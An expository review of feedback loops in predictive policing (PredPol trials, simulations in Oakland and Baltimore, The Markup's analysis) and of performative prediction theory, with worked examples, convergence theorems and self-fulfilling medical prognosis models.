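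Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map was chosen at random from two, one prepared by an algorithm and the other by a police analyst. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. The patrols were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the ethnic mix of people arrested, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled.

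The researchers attribute the doubling to the algorithm's accuracy, since its boxes contained more crime. To check this, they divided arrests in the boxes by the crimes reported there:

| Division | Analyst days | Algorithm days | Arrests per crime, analyst | Arrests per crime, algorithm | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 62 | 14.9% | 8.5% | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 82 | 70 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 0.34 |
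| Southwest | 117 | 117 | 10.3% | 10.7% | 0.75 |

The ratio of arrests to recorded crimes was no higher on algorithm days in two divisions and lower in the third, which supports their explanation. But the check is imperfect, because if officers in a box also record crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported, arrests and recorded crimes both rise and the ratio can stay the same.

The trial compares two ways of drawing a map on a given day. It can't detect a feedback loop, because the two methods shared a division and its crime records. Suppose patrols on algorithm days led officers to record extra burglaries in one neighbourhood. Both the algorithm and the analyst could then use those records for the next day's maps. After six months, both maps might send far too many officers to that neighbourhood, but the difference between algorithm days and analyst days would still be zero. Semsar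 and colleagues also note that they didn't study how patrols become concentrated after long use. A test of the loop would have to keep separate records for each method, for example by assigning whole divisions to one or the other for years.

The comparison with analysts also limits the conclusion about bias. If the analysts' maps led to biased arrests, the trial shows that the algorithm's maps were about as biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also have no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They expect their result to hold for similar data elsewhere, but say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

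The trial also provides evidence on deterrence, which would weaken a feedback loop. With an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% when officers used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. According to Akpinar and colleagues, a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell, while one in Pittsburgh reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers in Pittsburgh made four arrests in 20,000 hotspot patrols. Patrols like those would add almost no arrests to the records, so a feedback loop would have to depend on other kinds of report.

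### Hotspots from random data

In the Oakland simulation, the records were already uneven when the feedback loop began. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing algorithms*, tested whether a loop could start without uneven records. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares and ran PredPol's algorithm on the crimes that police recorded. Police had a baseline chance of recording each crime, usually 30%, and a higher chance in squares where the algorithm predicted more crime.

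Squares that had a few extra crimes by chance got more police attention, which produced more records and kept their predictions high. This loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although crime was still equally likely everywhere.

Chapman and colleagues blame the choice of model, because PredPol's aftershock formula can treat a chance cluster as the start of a trend. Semsar and colleagues object that limited patrols could explain the result just as well. They say the simulation sent police only to the ten highest-ranked regions. Even if the algorithm had ranked every region equally, only ten would have had police, and hotspots would have appeared in those ten.

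That account doesn't match the method Chapman and colleagues describe, in which the chance of recording a crime rises gradually with the prediction. But their experiment still doesn't show that the model causes the loop. When they ran the algorithm without any records generated by patrols, it correctly classified the random crime as background, and no hotspots formed. This shows that the loop needs patrol records, but to test whether it also needs PredPol's formula, they would have had to replace the formula and keep the patrols the same. The urn model suggests that the formula isn't necessary, because an urn that only counts crimes can also end up with a lopsided split between two areas with equal crime.

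The result also depends on how much crime there is and how much of it patrols reveal. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every square. Chapman and colleagues also tried much lower numbers, based on police data from Kent in England. The loop was weaker, and they call that result inconclusive. The squares also did not split when police recorded more crime everywhere and patrols added less. This agrees with the calculation for burglary, where patrols contribute few of the records and the loop is weak.

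### PredPol and ordinary crime maps in Baltimore

Police used crime maps long before they had forecasting software, so the practical question is often whether the software is worse than a map. To answer it, Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore compared PredPol with two density maps, which mark where recorded crimes have been closest together. The one-month map is closer to normal police practice than the one-year map. The simulation's eight settings varied residents' reports, the number of officers (40 or 400), and the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults).

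When results were averaged over the 300 days, PredPol usually did best on fairness as well as on the share of crimes detected. It had the smallest gap between the average shares of police that Black and White neighbourhoods received in five of the eight settings, and in six when the researchers accounted for each neighbourhood's crime. It also spread police most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six settings.

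But inequality grew in more settings under PredPol than under either map:

| Settings, out of eight, in which this gap grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

In most settings the gap between individual neighbourhoods also grew fastest under PredPol. A city that judged PredPol on its first few months could therefore choose it as the fairer system, even though it later became the less fair one. Semsar and colleagues think the one-year map might overtake PredPol in a longer simulation, but they didn't run one because changes in crime over a longer period would have been hard to separate from the effects of the feedback loop.

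The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the researchers included. PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but when it covered all crimes, in most settings PredPol increasingly sent them to White neighbourhoods, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. The Oakland study had led many people to expect such systems to be biased only against Black neighbourhoods.

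In some settings the racial gap shrank. In every such case, patrols were shifting towards the group that had fewer police at the start. If that shift continued, the gap would close and then open again in the other direction.

Three assumptions limit what the simulation can show about the real Baltimore: the city's crime records are complete, every neighbourhood reports the same share of its crimes, and patrols do not deter crime. The simulation's crime data also changed from month to month for reasons unrelated to patrols. None of the eight settings recorded every crime regardless of where officers were, so there was no measure of how much patrols would shift without a feedback loop. The measured trends therefore reflect both the loop and ordinary changes in crime.

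Even so, the comparison weakens the case for replacing the software with a density map, because density maps are built from the same records and patrols became more unequal under them too.

### Real predictions in 38 places

The Markup's analysis is the largest study of forecasts that PredPol sent to police. Gizmodo journalists working with The Markup found the forecasts on an unsecured server. After removing doubtful data, the reporters had 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents.

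In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of White residents. In 27, low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas. The pattern was common but not strong across whole cities. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between an area's number of predictions and the share of its residents who belonged to a group was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for White residents.

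PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, said that some areas got more predictions because people there reported more crime. The Markup couldn't test this because it had no independent measure of crime. The company's explanation could account for the disparities, but it wouldn't mean the forecasts were accurate. As in the Bogotá simulation, an area can have more reports because it has more crime or because its victims are more willing to call the police.

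The Markup describes a 2018 study, co-written by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that in Indianapolis the company's algorithm would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as White residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company didn't adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

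The Markup's data can't show whether a feedback loop was running, because the reporters added up each area's predictions over the whole period instead of tracking whether they became more concentrated. The reporters also examined arrest records from 11 police departments and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction for that day. This could mean that patrols deterred as many crimes as they uncovered, that arrests depend mostly on calls from the public, or that officers ignored the forecasts.

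### Use and regulation in 2026

Of the 13 US police agencies that answered The Markup's questions about PredPol in 2021, 11 had already stopped using it. One police chief called it "a useless tool", and another department said it had only confirmed what officers already knew.

Police still use predictive models. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, lists as one example of a deployed system a model that West Midlands Police use to predict knife crime. It warns of feedback loops when such models learn from offences that officers discover through stop and search. In the United States, forecasting has also spread to new kinds of data. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a September 2026 report by 404 Media that says Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police,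 who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units learn from the results of these stops, they too will get feedback only on the people police stop.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover software that predicts where crimes will happen, which is the kind all of these simulations study.

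### The missing field measurement

No study has yet measured the feedback loop in a deployed system. Forecasts can distort the records only if officers follow them, and how often officers do so is the most basic fact still missing. The little evidence available suggests that officers often don't follow them. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to under 2% of PredPol's predictions, though The Markup couldn't tell whether the records were complete. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute in the majority of predicted locations and more than an hour in a few.

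A police force could measure the loop by randomly dividing its districts into two groups. In one group, the software would retrain every day on new records. In the other, it would keep forecasting from the records that existed at the start. Officers would log their patrols, and the force would mark each new crime record as reported by a resident or discovered by an officer. If patrols became more concentrated in the districts with retraining than in the others, and a survey of victims found no matching change in crime, the difference would be the effect of the loop.

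PredPol's software recorded some of this data by tracking when officers entered each predicted box and how long they stayed. When The Markup requested these logs, nearly every agency refused, and many said they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access the information.

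## Performative prediction: models that change the data they are judged on

In patrol forecasting, loan scoring and house valuation, the choice of model affects the data that people later use to judge that model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general mathematical framework for this situation. It calls predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they predict. The framework can show whether repeated retraining converges and how good the resulting model is.

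*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces a similar question in economics to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts could not be reliable because publishing them would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Let $R(p)$ be the vote share a candidate gets after a pollster publishes the forecast $p$. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal of the unit square, where the forecast equals the result. For example, if a bandwagon effect gives $R(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p$, a forecast of 50% produces a result of 55%, but a forecast of 57.1% comes true.

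### Two kinds of good model

A machine-learning model makes many predictions at once, so the framework replaces $R$ with a *distribution map*. The map takes the model's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, and gives $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying that model. For a lender, that distribution would reflect any changes applicants make to their finances and the defaults that follow from the interest rates they are charged.

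If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The model appears twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data. Ordinary retraining takes account only of the first. It treats the latest data as fixed and finds the model that fits them best:

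$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this retraining step returns the same model. Retraining need not lead back to a stable model after a small disturbance. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other available model has a lower performative risk.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either −1 or +1, and the model predicts that the outcome is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Here, both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.2.

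Before anyone deploys a model, an outcome of 1 occurs 70% of the time when $x = 1$, so the ordinary solution is $\theta = 0.2$. Deploying that model raises the frequency to 74%, and retraining gives $\theta = 0.24$. Each later round follows the rule $\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_t$, so the next two values are 0.248 and 0.2496. They approach the stable point, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$, where the forecast and the frequency are both 75%.

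The stable model does not have the lowest performative risk. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected squared error is $p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second how far the forecast is from the true probability. Substituting the coin's values gives

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = 0.25 - 0.4\,\theta + 0.6\,\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 1/3$.

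| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast when $x = 1$ | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is overconfident because an exaggerated forecast pushes the outcome's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Compared with the stable model, it gains 0.0086 from the more predictable outcome and loses 0.0044 from its inaccurate forecast.

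Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing loss *learning*, which is fitting the present data better, and *steering*, which is moving the data to where prediction is easier. Steering can hurt people. If the outcome is loan repayment, applicants with $x = -1$ repay 25% of the time under the stable model and 23.3% under the optimal one. The lender's forecasts improve partly because some applicants become less likely to repay.

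A developer who had deployed the stable model would have no reason to switch, because on the data from that deployment the optimal model's loss is 0.1944, higher than the stable model's 0.1875. The optimal model does better only once it is deployed itself. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is therefore much easier to check than optimality. Checking stability requires one model and the data it produces, while checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would produce.

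The ordinary solution has a loss of 0.21 on data from before its launch and 0.194 on data from after it. The mix of inputs hasn't changed, so the whole improvement comes from outcomes moving towards the forecasts and falls under the second term of the Price equation.

A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts congestion. If $\varepsilon$ is −0.2, retraining overshoots as it moves from 0.2 to 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664, then settles at 0.167. The optimum is 0.143, which is underconfident because a more confident forecast would make the outcome less predictable.

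### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives three conditions under which retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

- The loss is *strongly convex* in the model's parameters, with constant $\gamma$. On any fixed data, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$, so there is one best model and moving away from it has a definite cost.
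- The loss is *smooth*, with constant $\beta$. A small change in a data point, or in the model, changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$ times as much.
- The distribution map is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive*, with $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The difference between two sets of data is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that cases would have to move to turn one set into the other.

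The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, a distance $d$ apart. By the third condition, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slope of the average loss at any given model differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ between the two sets of data. Now retrain on each set, and call the new models $G(\theta)$ and $G(\theta')$. The slope at $G(\theta')$ is zero on its own data, so on the other data it is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. But strong convexity makes the slope at least $\gamma$ times the distance from the best model, which on that data is $G(\theta)$. Putting the two together gives

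$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so every starting model converges to the same final model. The proof assumes that the best model lies inside the permitted range, but the result also holds at its edge. In the coin example only outcomes move, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.2, which matches the rate at which the sequence approached 0.25. At 0.2, three rounds remove 99% of the initial distance from the final model. At 0.9 this takes 44 rounds, and at 0.99 it takes 459.

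Retraining may never settle if the data react abruptly to the model. In one of the paper's examples, the model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, and the loss is its squared distance from the outcome. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. This could describe drivers who all avoid a road when the forecast congestion reaches a threshold. After a forecast of 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining gives 0. The outcome is then 1, and retraining gives 1 again. The forecast is as wrong as possible in every round, with a loss of 1. No stable model exists, but always forecasting one half would reduce the loss to 0.25.

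Even very weak feedback can make retraining alternate endlessly between two models if the loss has no curvature. Let the loss be the outcome times $\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and let deployment make every outcome equal to $\varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is any positive number, however small. If $\theta$ is positive, so are the outcomes, and the loss on them is lowest at $\theta = -1$. Deploying that model makes the outcomes negative, and the loss is then lowest at $\theta = 1$. A developer who took only a small step towards the minimum each time would approach the stable point at 0.

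The theorem also assumes that developers see the whole distribution after every deployment. If they see only a sample, the version in the original paper needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of variables. For ten features and an outcome, halving the margin of error multiplies the required sample by about 2,000. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work showing that this exponential growth isn't necessary. A model that updates a little after every case also converges under the same limit on feedback, and its expected squared distance from the point it converges to is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates. Developers can deploy less often by collecting more cases between deployments, but they then need more data in total.

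### Gaming as a special case

In *strategic classification*, where people alter their details to get a better decision, the distribution map follows from their incentives. A person with details $x$ and outcome $y$ chooses new details $x'$ to maximize the benefit minus the cost of the change, while $y$ stays the same. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, the benefit is a lower predicted risk of default, $-\theta \cdot x'$, and the cost is $\|x'-x\|^2/2\varepsilon$. Applicants alter the details they can change until a further change would cost as much as it gains, which gives $x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$ for those details.

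A lender that anticipated this response and chose the best model in advance would reach the performative optimum. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the best choice for a player who moves first and knows how others will reply. A lender that only retrains keeps correcting for the previous round of gaming.

The simulation used real records of 18,357 borrowers. Applicants could change three of ten features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large.

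The guarantee covers very little of this range. The researchers set $\gamma$ to about 0.054 and calculated that $\beta$ was at least 2, so $\varepsilon$ had to be below about 0.027. They measured features in standard deviations, so the guarantee holds only if a weight of 1 on a feature leads applicants to change it by less than 3% of a standard deviation. In practice, the theorem's condition was stricter than necessary. The model also converged for small values of $\varepsilon$ when it took one small step per round instead of retraining fully, although no tested value met the theorem's condition for that method.

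The simulated gaming was also unusually easy to correct because all applicants shifted their details by the same amount, which lowered their scores equally and left their ranking unchanged. Real applicants differ in how easily they can open or close a credit line, so their gaming would also change the ranking.

### How far a stable model is from the best one

If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ for each unit of change in a data point, then every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

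$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

When the data barely change in response to the model, a stable model is therefore almost optimal. The bound can be loose. For the coin, if we count only changes in the outcome, $L_z$ is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083. When feedback is strong, the bound gives little information. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining can converge to a stable point far from the optimum, or to different stable points depending on where it starts.

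### A stable model can be wrong

Stability and optimality are both defined on the data that a model's deployment produces. If those data misrepresent the world, a model can be stable, or even optimal, and still be badly wrong.

Consider the policing urn in a simplified form, in which police retrain only on the latest round of discovered incidents. Let $x$ be area A's share of patrols, and also the model's forecast of A's share of crime. A patrol finds crime at rate $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, so A's share of the new records, and the next forecast, is

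$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}.$$

If the areas have equal crime, this is $x$, so every division of patrols is stable, from 50–50 to 100–0, and the police can't tell from the data which one is correct. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, only the two extremes are stable, and the correct share for A, 47.6%, is not. When patrols start evenly split, B has more than 90% of them after 24 rounds of retraining. But if all patrols start in A, they stay there, because nobody records any crime in B.

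Looking for the performative optimum would make this worse. If the forecast is scored by its squared error on each recorded crime, counting 1 for a crime in A and 0 for one in B, then sending every patrol to A gives a perfect score. Every recorded crime is in A, the forecast is 100%, and the performative risk is zero. Sending every patrol to B also gives a risk of zero. With equal crime rates, the correct even split has a risk of 0.25, the highest of any division. The coin's optimum made outcomes slightly more predictable, whereas here the police records become perfectly predictable because the police patrol only half the city.

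The convergence theorem does not apply to this loop, because with equal crime rates the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is exactly 1. But meeting its conditions would not make the answer right. Add residents' reports with the same weight as discoveries, keep crime equal, and suppose that people in A report only half of their crimes while people in B report all of theirs. The next forecast is then

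$$\frac{x + 0.5}{1 + 1.5},$$

and the factor is 0.4. Retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, just as the theorem promises, and that model gives A a third of the patrols when it should have half.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at them never contradict the model. The same problem affects estimates of uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies how reliable a model's error margins are once retraining has settled. Margins calculated from such data measure how well the model predicts records that its own use helped produce, and they would be extremely narrow for a patrol model that keeps sending officers to the same area.

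### Memory and outside change

In the basic framework, a given model always produces the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before it. In real populations, the effects of earlier models persist. Users who left a voice assistant because of its errors may not return when it improves, and a person who defaulted under one lending model still has the default on record when the next model is deployed.

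Sometimes memory only delays the response. If people in the coin example moved halfway towards their full reaction each round, the first retraining would give 0.22 instead of 0.24, and a developer measuring the feedback then would find only half its true strength. The stable point would still be 0.25. In other cases history determines the outcome. In the urn example, early draws can fix the long-run split between two equal areas. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Brown and colleagues extended the theory in 2022 to data that depend on both the current model and the previous state of the population. Retraining still settles if that dependence is weak enough.

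The basic framework also leaves out changes that would have happened anyway. Lee and Zrnic include them through the mixture mentioned in the first section. In round $t$, the data follow the distribution

$$\alpha_t P_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta).$$

Here $P_t$ is the part that does not respond to the model, and $\alpha_t$ is its share. Each retraining shrinks the distance to the current stable point by multiplying it by some factor. If the share is a constant $\alpha$, that factor is $1-\alpha$ times as large, so the limit on $\varepsilon$ rises from $\gamma/\beta$ to $\gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$.

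This explains why residents' reports stabilize the policing loop. With equal crime, complete reporting and equal weights, reports make up two-thirds of the records, so the factor falls from 1 to 1/3 and an even split becomes the only stable point. This assumes that the model doesn't affect the reports. If heavy patrols discouraged people from calling the police, the reports would be part of the feedback too.

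Outside data help less if they keep changing, because the stable point then moves. Lee and Zrnic show that the total loss from lagging behind this point is at most a multiple of the model's initial distance from it plus the total distance it travels. They tested this on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, using a formula for how people would respond to the model. A larger share of outside data reduced the lag when those data stayed fixed, but increased it when they changed at random.

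### Neural networks and abrupt decisions

Requiring strong convexity rules out most modern models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by treating the data as a response to the model's predictions rather than its parameters. Loan applicants, for example, react to the decision they receive. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. If the network can approximate the ideal predictions well, retraining converges to a small neighbourhood of a stable model.

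In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data respond. They measure the change with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is infinite if one model produces a kind of case that another eliminates. This excludes the most severe forms of partial feedback, such as when a lender approves nobody of a certain type and so never sees whether they repay. They also show that the weaker earth mover's distance would not be enough, by giving an example in which retraining alternates between two models.

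Their test used a two-layer network and the same source of credit data as Perdomo and colleagues. Applicants whom the model rejected replaced the details they could change with those of another person chosen at random. The probability of rejection was the model's score plus a constant $\delta$, so even the safest applicant had a chance $\delta$ of rejection. The guarantee for networks holds only if $\delta$ is above two-thirds. Retraining converged when $\delta$ was 0.7 and 0.9, but few lenders reject their safest applicants that often.

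Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on only the latest data can't be guaranteed to converge faster than the original theorem states, because in some problems the distance shrinks no faster than that. Averaging the data from the last two rounds does better. In a version of the neural-network setting, it raises the largest factor for which they can guarantee convergence from 1 to about 1.155. In a credit simulation, using two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that followed each early deployment, and adding more rounds brought progressively smaller reductions.

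Averaging helps mainly when retraining overshoots. In a loop like the coin's, each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by a constant. If the constant is −1.1, the model swings more and more widely around the stable point, but averaging two rounds makes it converge. If the constant is +1.1, the model keeps moving away in the same direction, and averaging only slows it. Khorsandi and colleagues also show that averaging leaves the set of stable points unchanged, so it can't correct a stable point that is wrong.

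Abrupt reactions are another difficulty, because many institutions act when a score crosses a threshold. A school might offer tutoring to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, so a tiny change in the model can change whether a student is offered tutoring. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) obtain stability in such settings by considering a random mixture of the models deployed over time instead of the last one. Their result covers retraining on all the data gathered so far.

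The road forecast that alternated between 0 and 1 shows why this helps. If the forecaster predicts the average of all past outcomes, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching one half. The loss falls towards 0.25, although no stable forecast exists.

Farina and Perdomo present their result as an explanation of why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true of loops in which the model never settles. But in the policing loop the model settles on the wrong division of patrols, which a guarantee of stability does not prevent.

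### Learning from people who react

A company often tries a model on some people before using it on everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well such a trial predicts the model's performance when people in the trial, people outside it, or both react to the predictions. In the worst case, the two groups react in opposite ways. For example, drivers in the trial might follow a navigation app's forecasts and make them look accurate, while drivers elsewhere act against the forecasts and make them wrong.

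Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error. The limits grow with the share of people in the trial who react, so developers get less reliable information about everyone else when their model changes more lives. If a constant share of people react, the limit stays above zero however large the trial is.

They also find that the first model, trained before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee. Retraining on the same people after they have reacted loosens it, although the later data help to estimate how many people outside the trial will react. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which is about retraining on the whole population that the model will serve. (Rodemann and colleagues credit Kirev and colleagues with a partial answer in 2025 for models trained only once, which covers yes-or-no predictions and data that shift in a simple linear way.)

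To show the size of the limits, the researchers used German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded detail change within 14 days. Treating those changes as reactions to a model that predicts long-term unemployment, the researchers calculated with 95% confidence that the model's loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30. Of that, 0.01 came from the limited sample size and 0.29 from the 3% of people whose details changed. Predicting a 50% chance of long-term unemployment for everyone would produce a loss of 0.69, so a limit of 0.30 is too loose to be much use to an employment agency.

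### Tests with real records and invented reactions

These studies test the theory mostly on real people's data, but they assume or simulate how those people respond to a model.

| Study | What it adds | Records | How people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | The framework and convergence theorem | Credit | A formula for gaming |
| Mofakhami and colleagues | Neural networks | Credit | Rejected applicants get random new details |
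| Khorsandi and colleagues | Use of older data | Credit, plus a ride-hailing simulation | As above for credit |
| Lee and Zrnic | Outside change | Credit cards | A formula for gaming |
| Rodemann and colleagues | Trials on a sample | German job seekers | Recorded changes in one group, simulated job training in another |

The first three use credit data from the same online competition. The German study comes closest to a real deployment, but its records contain no predictions, so nobody can tell which of the 1,816 changes a model would have caused. Rodemann and colleagues call it a "mere illustration" and note that historical records of predictions are usually unavailable.

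None of the five has measured $\varepsilon$ in a working system, although the convergence theorem depends on it. Measuring it would require deploying at least two models to similar groups and comparing the resulting data. Until someone does this for a particular lender or police force, the theory can show which kinds of loop would settle and where, but not whether that organisation's loop is one of them.

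## Predictions that look accurate because they were acted on

A *self-fulfilling prediction* comes true, or looks accurate, because someone acted on it. Doctors may use a patient's predicted outcome to choose a treatment, which then affects the outcome. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, it is partly measuring the results of its own decisions. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that a model can score better after deployment because patients have come to harm.

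### More deaths and a higher score

In the main example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It uses its records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital reserves radiotherapy for those with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones don't respond at all, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the only patients it helps.

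The example has no figures, so the numbers here are invented. With treatment, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, as do 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. Without treatment, 20 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
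| Only slow-growing | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Only fast-growing | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |

Here the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that with two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group with the better predicted survival and the share of deaths that come from the other group. When the hospital treats everyone, both shares are 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. When it treats only slow-growing tumours, the shares are 60 out of 80 survivors and 80 out of 120 deaths, so the AUC is 0.71.

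The model is the same throughout. All 20 extra deaths occur among patients it had already ranked lower, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Treating only fast-growing tumours would have halved the use of radiotherapy without causing more deaths, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. Anyone choosing between the two policies by AUC would pick the one with 20 more deaths.

### When the same change means benefit or harm

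Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if some group of patients has worse outcomes after its deployment than before, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. This technical definition of self-fulfilling includes even a model that changes nothing.

The main theorem assumes that doctors treated either everyone or no one before deployment, that afterwards they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. A supporting result identifies many of these models by showing that the AUC always rises if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. A hospital that stops giving a life-prolonging treatment to the patients with the worst outlook therefore harms them and improves its model's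 score. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on old data, so a model that does well in a validation study can still cause this harm.

A change in AUC can still be informative to someone who knows what doctors did before:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
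| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

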